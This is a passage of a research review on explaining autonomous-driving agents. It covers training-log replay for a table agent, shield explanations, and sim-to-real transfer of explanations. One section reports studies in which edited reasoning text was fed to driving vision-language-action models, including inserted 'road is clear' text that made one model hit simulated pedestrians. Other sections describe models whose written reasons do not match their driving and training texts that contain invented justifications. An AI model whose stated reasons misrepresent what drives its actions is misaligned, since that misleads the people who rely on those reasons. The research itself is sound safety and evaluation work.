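### Replaying the training log

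The team logged every update. Replaying the log from the same starting table reproduces the trained agent exactly, so the team could replay it with changes to compute what the agent would have become. One replay skips all the bad experiences. Another keeps them but removes their penalties, though leaving the road still ends the episode.

Training had six stages, each starting from the table the previous one produced. The team ran each version of the agent from 40 starting positions not used in training and counted how often it reached the goal.

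| Stage | All experiences | Bad experiences removed | Only penalties removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more damage than removing the whole experiences, probably because an agent that cuts a corner without a penalty learns only that cutting the corner made progress. From one start with a pedestrian, the full agent stopped and then went on to the goal, while the agent trained without penalties hit the pedestrian.

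Some of the drop from 33 to 0 may be unrelated to the content of the experiences. In the full task, the team edited 75,614 of 344,627 updates (22 per cent) and did not try removing the same number of ordinary ones. Many of the agent's choices are also nearly ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two highest values, so a small disturbance can change them.

### Why the agent braked and steered left

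To explain single decisions, the team took starting points from which the full agent reached the goal and an edited one failed. In the last two seconds before each failure, it found the last decision where the full agent would have acted differently. After removing duplicates, it had 47 decisions. For each one, it searched for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal changed the full agent's choice. If the failing agent had trained without penalties, the team instead removed only the penalties from those experiences.

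The search found such a group every time, and in 46 of the 47 cases the agent switched to the failing agent's action. For 25 decisions, a single experience was enough. The search covered only experiences in the same state and in the states the two actions led to, so a smaller group might exist elsewhere.

In one example, the full agent braked and steered left, while the agent trained without bad experiences drove straight with the throttle open and left the road. The explanation is a road departure in training episode 435, when the full agent had tried driving straight with the throttle open in the same state. That departure lowered the action's value from 41.65 to 32.53.

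| Training log | Value of left and brake minus value of straight and throttle | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Without the penalty for that departure | 0.48 | Left and brake |
| Without that departure | −1.49 | Straight and throttle |

The departure therefore moved the margin by 7.63. The penalty accounts for most of this (5.66), and the remaining 1.97 comes from the other reward in that step and from the episode ending there. Without the penalty, the agent would still have chosen to brake, though only just. Only removing the whole experience changes the decision, so "because it was penalised for going straight" is an incomplete explanation, though it sounds natural.

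As a control, the team removed the same number of bad experiences, chosen at random from elsewhere in the log, and the choice never changed. A table agent passes that control easily, because each update changes a single entry and can affect other states only through later updates. The team also ran a more demanding control, removing ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the failing action in the same state. This changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences, so for some decisions the bad experiences are only part of the reason.

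In 29 of the 46 groups, the experiences were earlier attempts at the failing action that ended with the car over the lane edge, in the oncoming lane or off the road, so we learn more from these explanations about how the agent stays in its lane than about how it yields.

### Handing over the wheel

The team also tested whether the explained decisions matter for driving. A failing agent drove up to the decision, and then the full agent took over, using either its normal table or a table replayed without the experiences that explained the decision. Of the ten runs, the team excluded one that had gone off course before the handover. The full agent reached the goal in three of the remaining nine with its normal table. Without the explaining experiences, it failed in all nine, each time with the same event and after the same number of steps as the agent it had replaced.

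In those three runs, a handful of experiences determined whether the car finished or instead crashed or left the road. In the other six, the handover came one to four decisions (at most 0.8 seconds) before the car left the road, and the full agent couldn't recover. The explained decision was real in these cases too, but changing it came too late to affect the outcome. Nine runs are very few, and their starting positions came from the set the team used to decide when a training stage was finished.

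Several other limits affect what the explanations are worth:

- The replay gives the effect of editing a fixed log. An agent that actually trained without penalties would have explored differently, and the rule-based teacher that helped train it would have stepped in at different moments.
- The team trained each stage once, so the 40 starts test one table and not the training method.
- The full agent passed through the explained state itself in only 38 of the 140 failures behind the 47 decisions. Most explanations concern situations that it normally avoids.
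- In 5 of the 47 decisions, the agent had never updated the value of the action it chose, and 4 were exact ties that it settled by the order of the actions in a list.
- Seven coarse facts can give two different traffic situations the same state.

Even with these limits, the replay gives the exact effect of a training experience on a decision, which no test of a neural network in the previous sections did. Irfan and colleagues suggest using it to check methods that only estimate such effects. Their own method does not work when a network replaces the table, because every update to a network's shared weights can change its output in every state.

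### Shields and the trees that explain them

Another way to keep exact answers is to leave the network unexplained and explain a program that limits what it can do. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* does this with a shield, which removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices at every step. To build one, the team needs a model of the driving world that lists its states and the probability of moving from each to the next. For each state and action, a program then computes the risk of breaking the safety rule within h steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards:

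risk(state, action, h) = sum over next states of (probability of that state × its lowest risk within h − 1 steps)

The shield allows an action if its risk is at or below a threshold. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky one. In the highway task, the safety rule is to stay 20 metres from other vehicles, the threshold is zero and the number of steps is unlimited.

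A shield is a lookup table too long to read easily, so the team explains it with trees. A decision tree first classifies the state as safe, critical (only some actions are safe), dangerous (none is safe) or already unsafe. If the driver asks about a critical state, a smaller tree shows which actions are allowed. For a blocked action, a third tree lists the likely consequences. In the team's example, a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the proposed action is to keep the same speed. The state is critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres, and only braking is allowed because the distance is below 5 metres. Keeping the same speed would put the car at position 5 after one step, and even braking from there would end in a collision.

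The table gives the size of the shield in the four highway tasks and the number of nodes in the trees.

| Highway task | Shield entries | One tree for the whole shield | Tree that classifies states | Trees for actions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, changeable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
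| Three lanes, changeable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the last task, just under 70 nodes for the tree that classifies states and an average of 36 for the others. Either way, the trees are thousands of times smaller than the shield, and the classifying tree is right for every state in the model. But adding a third lane and a changeable speed increased the shield from 358 entries to 232,216. The trees also stay small only if someone supplies useful quantities to split on, such as the distance left before the car has to brake. The team measured explainability by the trees' size and did not ask people whether they understood them.

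The answers are exact for the model of the highway, which differs slightly from the highway simulator. In the task with three lanes and changeable speed, the agent occasionally crashed during training even though the shield allowed no risk. The team attributes these crashes to inaccuracies in the model. A tree could therefore correctly show that the shield had classified a lane change as safe just before the car crashed.

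A shield also explains only part of the behaviour. If it blocks everything except braking, "the other actions were unsafe" fully explains why the car braked, whatever the network preferred. If it allows three actions, it doesn't explain why the network picked one of them. A tester can at least measure how often the shield changes the choice by running the network without it in the same states.

### A network small enough to read

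Dahra (2025), in *Interpreting autonomous driving agents with attention based architecture*, examined the internals of a driving agent's network. The agent crosses the highway-env junction among up to 14 other vehicles and can only slow down, keep its speed or speed up. It gets a reward of 1 for driving at top speed and −5 for a collision. The network has about 34,000 weights, calculated from the list of its layers.

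One part of the network turns seven facts about the agent's own car into 64 numbers, and another does the same for each of the other vehicles. An attention layer then compares the agent's car with every vehicle and gives each one a weight, and the output layers turn the weighted mixture into a value for each action. Dahra multiplied the weight matrices together to see which facts pass through most strongly, and compared the result with that from an untrained network. For the agent's own car, the largest weights were on its position along the y-axis and the cosine of its heading. For other vehicles, they were on the x and y positions, the speed along the y-axis, and the sine of the heading.

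Integrated Gradients, averaged over 30 episodes, identified a vehicle's presence, coordinates and heading as important. Dahra counts this as further support. But the agreement is only partial, because the matrices linking attention to action also give speed a large weight, which Integrated Gradients did not. Multiplying matrices describes a network fully only if there are no nonlinear operations between them, and the analysis also merged four attention heads that the network computes separately.

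The post is a course project of up to four weeks. Dahra describes as unverified the claims that attention to a vehicle's presence and speed increases as the vehicle approaches, and that the agent reacts to nearby vehicles. Both depend on whether the network computes something like a distance. Dahra couldn't explain why the x-coordinate of the agent's own car seemed to matter so little. One suggested follow-up is to move the junction along the y-axis and see whether the agent still copes, because it may have memorised where the junction is.

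That last test would probably be more informative than any of the heat maps, and it would be easy to run in highway-env. The agent also isn't very reliable. Two of its ten evaluation runs ended with a score of −1. Only collisions give negative reward, so it must have crashed in both. An explanation of how it avoids collisions should be tested on those runs too.

### Editing what a large model writes

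CW-Net's robotaxi planner is larger than this, and vision-language-action models such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5, with about ten billion weights, are larger still. Nobody can multiply out the matrices of these models and read off the result. But the models generate a written reason before they output a path for the car, and a tester can change that reason.

Such a test is needed because a model's text can match its driving perfectly without influencing it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that in some designs the text and the path both come from the same visual features, and the path does not explicitly depend on the text.

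*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in the CARLA simulator, using scenes with a single critical feature, such as a pedestrian, a stopped car, a stop sign or a light frozen at red. A program checked the models' text against the simulator's state. Near a red light, ORION usually mentioned the light but got its colour right only 54 per cent of the time, while Alpamayo-1.5 got it right 87 per cent of the time.

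The team then measured whether the text and the driving agreed, for example whether the car slowed when the text called for slowing. ORION had the highest agreement, between 74 and 100 per cent depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5 fell as low as 13 per cent at medium range from a stopped car, apparently because it slowed early and its text still called for braking afterwards. By this measure alone, ORION's explanations are more faithful.

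Replacing the text reversed that ranking. The team took a text that ORION had written while braking, gave it to ORION on an empty road, and compared the new planned path with the original.

| Text given to ORION | Steps with a shorter path | Average change in distance at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own text from a moment of braking | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
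| The word "depicts" repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The text clearly affects the path, but not through its meaning. A tester who tried only the first text would have concluded that ORION brakes for the reasons it gives.

Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of its text. Text about a car ahead shortened its planned path by 0.39 metres at 2 seconds, text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35, and text about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08. When the model drove with the false car in its text throughout, it was 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. An earlier version, Alpamayo-R1, responded to the edits a third to a fifth as strongly. Both versions have the same design, but the newer one has a stronger base model and was trained with more data and with reinforcement learning to connect text and action.

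The text can make the model drive dangerously. Nguyen and colleagues put an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It still stopped when a stationary car filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it had stopped every time. However, Alpamayo learned from real video, so CARLA's images are unfamiliar to it, and the researchers expect the text to matter less when the model can see better.

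### The same test on real recordings

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited the text on recordings of real traffic, including the kind of data that Alpamayo normally receives. A model may react to any unfamiliar wording, so they also paraphrased each text without changing its meaning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

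effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase

The change is the average distance, in metres, between matching points on the old and new paths. For comparison, the team also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Meaningless filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Cameras blanked |
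|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION react more to removal of the text than to changes in its content. Alpamayo-1.5 reacts more to changes in content, and is the only model that responds strongly to all three changes of decision. These results match those from CARLA for the three models that both teams tested. Because the teams used different images and different edits, the agreement makes the ranking quite convincing.

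The team describes the link between text and driving as weak, because even the largest effect for Alpamayo-1.5 is only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a very demanding comparison, since a car with no camera input has lost nearly everything it needs. An average shift of 0.64 metres could still matter a great deal next to a cyclist.

A simpler check compares the direction in the text with the direction of the path. When AutoVLA wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes. For Alpamayo-1.5 the figure was 71 of 155, about chance, and its "left" and "right" paths ended only 0.01 metres apart at the median. So the model whose text most influences its path is also poor at describing where the path goes. This may be because the text affects speed much more than steering. The edits changed speed, steering or both, so measuring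 their effects along the road and across it separately would test this.

### Removing the object that the model names

Manalu and colleagues also took the object that a model gave as its reason and removed it from every camera frame with an image-editing network. The model then wrote a new text and planned a new path. They did this for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 by AutoVLA. The new texts no longer cited the missing object, but the paths did not always follow the new texts. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its stated manoeuvre but kept nearly the same path. The team found these cases by inspection and does not report how often they occurred.

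In a simulator, removing an object takes one command and leaves no traces. Here the team had to compare three editing methods, have five people rate the results, and discard scenes where traces of the removed vehicle, such as the glow of a tail light, were still visible.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asks models what would change if an object were absent. It sorts the visible objects in recorded street scenes into those that affect the car now, those that could affect it within half a second, and those that are irrelevant, as the parked car is in the stop rule. A language model proposed the classification, and human reviewers corrected it in 46 per cent of the scenes. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the 7,285 questions correctly, compared with 45.8 per cent expected from guessing.

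Models that answered the questions more accurately did not plan better paths. The correlation between accuracy and path error was −0.1. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so it is too early to call the two abilities unrelated. A correlation across models also doesn't show whether a particular model uses its own text. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing, but the team counted unreadable answers as wrong, so formatting may explain part of the low score.

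In one scene, the team did replace the models' texts with texts that called for conflicting manoeuvres, and Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change. This seems to contradict the other two studies, but a single scene with a strong visual cue could easily give this result. Nguyen and colleagues also found no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. The text's effect probably varies from scene to scene, so a test needs many scenes to measure it.

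### Training for faithful reasoning

Developers have tried to train models so that the text matches the driving. In *WorkDrive* (2026), a model for roadworks, the reward multiplies a score for correct format by a score for how well the declared manoeuvre agrees with the curve of the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) argues that such systems mostly treat the reasoning as a way to get better paths, and leave open whether it is reliable when the car is driving. ORION's results in CARLA are another reason for caution, because a model can score well on agreement even when the meaning of its text doesn't affect its driving.

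*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* computes exact explanations from a model of the road, but a network's written reasons need a judge. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* trains one, called Pinocchio, to check five links: scene to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, justification to path, and manoeuvre to path. Training then rewards the driving model for consistent links as well as for an accurate path. The paper reports results on about 20,000 German driving scenes.

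| Training | Path error | All five links consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like the expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Reward from Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio was trained on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also graded the final texts, so Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce texts that Gemini grades highly. However, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of the links in a sample.

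The team also painted hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists into 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded properly in both text and path in 7.6 per cent of them (about five scenes), compared with 4.6 per cent (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper presents this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but a difference of about two scenes could easily be chance. The team proves that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness in its strict sense, because a network can write a consistent text and compute the path some other way.

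Part of the problem may start with the training texts. Developers often have a large model write these texts to explain recorded human driving, and show it where the car went next. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, found that this encourages the model to make things up. Human raters found severe hallucinations in 50 per cent of the texts written with the future path in view and in 29 per cent of those written without it. In one case, the model justified a turn by citing a mandatory-turn sign that wasn't there.

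To fix this, they make the model commit to a decision from the scene alone before showing it several candidate paths to choose from. They trained one model in three ways and had a larger model grade its reasoning from 0 to 1.

| Candidate paths shown | Reward | Correct path chosen | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | Correct choice | 61.1% | 0.428 |
| After the decision | Correct choice | 76.4% | 0.442 |
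| After the decision | Correct choice and sound reasoning | 77.9% | 0.658 |

Showing the paths later improved the choices a lot but barely improved the reasoning. The reasoning improved only when the team rewarded it separately, and by then the choices had little room to improve. Someone who looked only at the chosen paths would barely notice the difference between the last two models.

### What size takes away

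With the table agent, a tester can compute how one road departure in episode 435 affected one decision. Answering the same question for Alpamayo-1.5 would require retraining a model with ten billion weights, and the answer would still depend on randomness in training. The shield can give exact answers only with a complete list of states, which no one has for camera images. Results for the large models are averages over a sample of scenes, often scored by another model, and they can change with the sample.

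Interventions on the input and the written reasoning work on networks of every size, as do the controls that make them trustworthy. Before editing the training log, Irfan and colleagues confirmed that replaying it unchanged produced the same table. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed that the path didn't change when they fed each model's own text back in. Paraphrasing a text serves roughly the same purpose as removing data from a log at random, since both make a change that shouldn't matter.

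These tests could be stricter if the model followed a known rule. Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues used the models as their developers released them, so nobody knew the true reason for any decision. In a toy simulator, a designer could plant a shortcut in a vision-language-action model, as Safaei and colleagues did with a steering network, and check whether the model's written reasons mention it.

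## Whether explanations found in simulation hold for real scenes

Suppose an explanation method correctly reports that a network stops at a simulated junction because the light is red. With input from a real camera, the network may no longer stop, or it may stop for a different reason. The method that gave the most accurate explanations in the simulator may also not be the most accurate for real images. Researchers have extensively studied whether behaviour transfers from simulation to real scenes. They have studied much less whether the reasons for that behaviour transfer, and hardly at all whether the rankings of explanation methods do.

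A network's behaviour can carry over while its reasons do not, because many different inputs produce the same output. Take an invented network that reads two cues from an image, each between 0 and 1, and stops the car if the score is above 0.5:

score = 0.6 × red light + 0.6 × stationary car

In the simulated image, the traffic light is crisp but the car ahead is a crude model that the network barely recognises, so the readings are 0.9 for the light and 0.1 for the car. In a real image of the same junction, low sun washes out the traffic light and the car is easy to recognise, so the readings are 0.2 for the light and 0.9 for the car.

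| Image | Score | Without the light | Without the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.60, stop | 0.06, go | 0.54, stop |
| Real | 0.66, stop | 0.54, stop | 0.12, go |

The same network stops in both rows, but "because the light is red" is a faithful explanation only for the simulated image. An engineer who compared only the stops would not notice this difference until the car reached a red light in low sun with nobody waiting at it.

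### Small cars and their simulated twins

The best evidence on behaviour comes from model cars. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre indoor track with a detailed simulation of both. Three lane-keeping networks drove 50 laps in each setting. The distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable, but this is a weak test because two drives can contain the same mix of angles in a different order. The car's position in the lane differed, and the networks' outputs were more uncertain on the real car. The team suspects that image noise, changing light and the delay between a command and the wheels' response caused these differences.

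The team then disturbed the images with effects such as blur, fog and noise. In 58 per cent of 285 combinations of network and disturbance, the outcome was equally severe in simulation and on the real car. It was worse on the real car in 27 per cent and worse in simulation in 15 per cent. With adversarial patterns, which are small image changes calculated to mislead a network, the outcome was worse in simulation in 16 of 36 tests and worse on the real car in none.

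These results have limited bearing on explanations because the team trained separate copies of each network for the two tracks, and the copies could have learned different cues even where they drove similarly.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by running one network, trained on real images, in every setting. They also tested a modular system that locates obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them. They added two mixed settings between full simulation and fully real driving. In one, a real car moves but receives simulated sensor data, and in the other, the car receives real sensor data with simulated objects drawn in. The table gives the number of failed runs.

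| System and test | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, simulated objects in real data | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular system, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The simulation produced failures that did not happen on the real track and missed others that did. When the team gave the modular planner the exact positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track, so its failures came from perception. The simulated car also handled differently, with a left-turn radius of about 1 metre compared with 1.8 metres for the real car, but the team found that differences in perception mattered more.

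Drawing simulated objects into real images could also help test explanations. A designer could add a traffic light to the camera feed, always know its colour and switch it at will. The light would still look artificial, but the shadows, buildings and parked cars that the network might use as shortcuts would be real.

Behaviour can carry over much better when the simulated scenes are reconstructed from real drives. In *RealEngine* (2025), the scores of planned paths differed by only about 1 per cent between real and simulated sensor data. However, the test was open-loop, and the planned paths could have differed within a scene even though the scores were similar.

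Most of the closed-loop evidence above comes from a few indoor tracks. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies and points out that experiments on small cars do not by themselves establish what full-size cars will do. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one of sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes, and none of these categories is specifically about the reasons for a network's decisions.

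### The same street, recorded and generated

Safaei and colleagues measured reasons directly in the same study as the planted-cue experiment. They used KITTI, a collection of recorded drives, and Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-graphics copy in which the virtual camera follows the real one frame by frame. They took 96 matched scenes from three of these drives.

The synthetic images came from ten generators trained to reproduce the Virtual KITTI frames from maps labelling the objects in each scene. One generator was trained only to match the target image, while the other nine were also trained to preserve a driving network's output or the evidence behind it. Three driving networks with fixed weights then processed the real and generated images. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks the lane lines. This gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons.

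To find the evidence behind an output, the team used the same search for a small image change as in the planted-cue experiment. A program adjusts the pixels to minimise

(output − target)² + w × average pixel change + 0.001 × roughness

The target is the network's own output shifted by 0.1. For the two networks that mark regions, the output is the average probability they give to the region. The weight w rises halfway through the search to penalise large changes more heavily. The roughness term discourages isolated specks. The program keeps the step with the smallest average change among those that achieve at least 80 per cent of the shift. The decisive-evidence map shows the size of that change at each pixel, averaged over the colour channels.

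The team averaged each map over a grid of 16 by 16 cells and compared the real scene with its generated counterpart:

distance = average over the 256 cells of (real map − synthetic map)²

If similar outputs indicated similar evidence, this distance would fall as output agreement rose, and the correlation would be strongly negative. The table gives the rank correlations for the 96 scenes and for 60 scenes from two other drives, which the team had not used to train the generators.

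| Network | Average output agreement | Correlation, 96 scenes | 95% interval | Correlation, held-out scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.32 | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 | −0.07 |
| Drivable area | 0.45 | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Lane lines | 0.12 | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 | −0.02 |

All the correlations are weak, and the one for steering on the main set has the wrong sign. On the held-out scenes, none is distinguishable from zero. How well the outputs matched was therefore almost no help in predicting whether the measured evidence matched.

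However, the outputs often did not match well. An agreement of 0.32 for steering is what a constant difference of about 0.23 would give, more than twice the shift that defines the evidence map. Three generators, all trained with the steering network, produced visibly broken images, but the correlations are still weak without them, at +0.29, −0.07 and −0.06. Many of these comparisons are therefore poor examples of a network taking the same action for a different reason, because its behaviour had already changed.

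The team also looked for such examples by ranking every comparison on how right the image looked (similarity to the target image combined with output agreement) and on how far the evidence had shifted. In 426 comparisons, or 14.8 per cent, the image ranked high on looking right but its evidence had shifted relatively far. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected share would be 13.5 per cent (95 per cent range 12.6 to 14.3). Images that looked right were therefore slightly more likely than others to have shifted evidence. Because the ranks are relative, some of the 426 may have quite different outputs. The team's individual examples are more convincing. In one, the steering agreement was 0.94, a difference of about 0.01, but the map highlighted different parts of the image.

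### How far to trust the distance

A weak correlation can also mean that one of the two quantities is badly measured. When the team checked the distances using plain gradient maps, they got similar results for the drivable area but not for steering or lane lines (the rank correlation for lane lines was 0.11). For those two, a scene pair with a large shift by one method could easily have a small shift by the other. Random variation in the search is probably not the main cause, because repeating the search from slightly different starting images gave similar maps, with average rank correlations between 0.82 and 0.93.

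The result for the drivable area is the best supported. Both methods give similar distances there, and both sets of distances are only weakly related to output agreement. However, the distance for this network depends more on the size of the change the output needs than on its location in the image. To check whether this explained the weak relation to the outputs, the team used a version of the distance that ignores size, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.05.

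Sorting the maps by object type gives some idea of what shifted. Poles, traffic lights, terrain and vegetation had less influence in the generated images than in the real ones. None of these three networks has to obey traffic lights, but in a car that does, their loss of influence would matter a great deal. Lights also cover only a few grid cells, and the training of some generators deliberately discouraged weight on vegetation and terrain.

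*Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), the group's earlier paper, reported that training a generator to preserve the evidence worked. In the newer, stricter benchmark, none of the specially trained generators did significantly better than the ordinary one. The team had changed both the training method and the test, so it cannot tell which is responsible for the different results.

This benchmark doesn't directly test explanations in toy simulators. It uses single images, so the networks' outputs don't affect what they see next. The networks perceive the road but don't follow traffic rules, and the synthetic images come from generators trained to imitate a detailed copy of a real street. A toy simulator differs from the road in many more ways, so the shifts could well be larger, but these results can't show by how much. The check takes about one second per map, and Safaei and colleagues recommend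 it for choosing which scenes to inspect. They do not treat a small distance as proof of safety.

### Other comparisons of evidence

Earlier studies compared which image regions influence networks' outputs in real and simulated scenes. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, used image-translation networks to make simulated images look real, then measured how well a lane-keeping network's GradCAM maps covered the lane. For three of the six translators, the errors in both steering and lane coverage were statistically indistinguishable from those on real images. This is encouraging, but maps with similar average errors can still differ in individual scenes, and lane coverage only measures agreement with a human's idea of a good reason. Realism was also a poor predictor of lane-coverage error, whose correlation with a standard measure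 of image similarity ranged from −0.37 to +0.35, depending on the translator.

*A Study on Quantifying Sim2Real Image Gap in Autonomous Driving Simulations* (2023) reports a similar improvement inside a lane-detection network. Adapting the simulated images to look real raised the similarity between attention maps for real and simulated images from 0.88 to 0.97 in the deepest layer compared. Random images scored 0.50. In an earlier layer, the similarity fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.89.

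In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) erased a pedestrian from recorded images of 246 real street scenes and compared the planned paths with and without the person. In 32 scenes, SimLingo, a vision-language-action model trained in CARLA, planned a path closer to the pedestrian when the person was visible, and in 13 it planned a path further away. An explanation such as "I am keeping clear of the pedestrian" would be false in most of these 45 scenes.

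The team did not repeat the test in CARLA, so it is unclear whether SimLingo responded properly to pedestrians there and lost the ability on real images. Models trained on real driving did not do well either. In 787 cases across all six models, the path a model planned without seeing the pedestrian came within a metre of them. The models clearly avoided the pedestrian in only 15 of those cases.

It may be possible to train a network to rely on the same features in real scenes as in simulation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small robot car entirely in simulation. They used an attribution method, DeepLIFT, to identify the parts of each image that mattered to an already trained policy. A program then varied colour, texture and lighting, mostly outside those parts, while preserving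 shapes. The policy trained with these variations drove further on the physical car than the policies it was compared with, and its attribution maps were more consistent between simulated and real views. Some of that consistency may result from using attribution maps to guide the training.

### What toy simulators leave out

Sensor noise changes what counts as a good reason. In highway-env the agent receives exact positions and speeds by default, and in a grid world it receives the facts themselves. A camera gives only evidence about the light. Suppose that the light is red half the time, that the camera reads its colour correctly 80 per cent of the time, and that cars are standing at the line in 90 per cent of red phases and 20 per cent of green ones. If the camera reads "green" and cars are standing at the line, then, assuming independent errors,

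probability of red = (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.53

Without the cars it would be 0.20. A network that gives weight to the standing cars is taking a shortcut in a simulator with perfect sensors, but on a real road it is using sensible evidence. If the reference explanation mentions only the light, the network would count as wrong in both places.

Ambiguous signs cause a different problem. Every GridDrive cell has a definite speed limit, so the reference explanation starts from known facts. On a real street, a driver may first have to work out whether a sign applies to this lane or to the slip road, or whether a half-covered sign is still in force. An explanation that says only "the limit is 50" then omits how the driver interpreted the sign, which is the part of the decision most likely to be wrong.

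Drivers on real roads also break rules. In highway-env's junction task, the simulator stops the yielding car when it predicts a conflict, so "I have right of way" can be a complete reason for driving on. On a real road, a careful driver also checks that the other car is slowing down. An agent trained only among cars that obey the rules gains little from learning that check, and if the ruleset used for scoring omits it, an explanation that leaves it out will still get full marks.

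Finally, in a toy simulation, the car normally does what the agent chooses. Real vehicles also have backup systems that an explanation of the policy does not cover, such as the emergency brake that stopped Motional's robotaxi for the cyclist. A designer could add all four complications to a simulator and see which ones lower an explanation method's score.

### Whether the best method stays the best

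No published study appears to have ranked the same explanation methods both in a driving simulator and on real driving data. *Noise-Free Explanation for Driving Action Prediction* (2024) compares attribution methods on 1,000 real driving images but not in simulation.

The main obstacle is that real images come without a reference explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a network may classify a real picture by its background, so an outline of the main object is not a reliable reference. Human labels are a partial substitute. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses recorded street scenes in which annotators marked the objects relevant to the driver's decision, and describes them as the only such resource. Ranking explanation methods against those labels would test whether the explanations seem plausible to people, not whether they are faithful to the network.

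Researchers therefore often rank methods on real images with removal tests and similar measures, but these can give a different order from a known answer even on the same images. *AttributionLab* (2023) ranks eight attribution methods on a synthetic task with a known answer, then ranks them again with three measures that don't need one. Integrated Gradients came seventh by the known answer and first by two of the three measures. The paper reports rank correlations of 0.02, 0.47 and 0.65 with the true ranking, but the ranks in its table give −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. Both sets include a correlation near zero, so at least one widely used measure is useless for recovering the true order in this task.

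Evidence from outside driving is mixed. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) finds that rankings of explanation methods usually carry over between datasets and network designs if the data are not too different, while *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) finds that they vary widely with the setting. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes such conflicts to inconsistent choices, such as what replaces removed pixels. Moving from a grid world to camera images is a much larger change than moving between photo datasets, so the first paper's finding may not apply.

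Researchers could make up for the missing reference by training a steering network to depend on a cue that they can add to both real and simulated images. The reason for the network's output would then be known in both settings. After confirming by intervention that the network depends on the cue in each setting, they could rank the same explanation methods once on real images and once on simulated ones, by how well they find the cue.

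## Whether explanations help people predict the car

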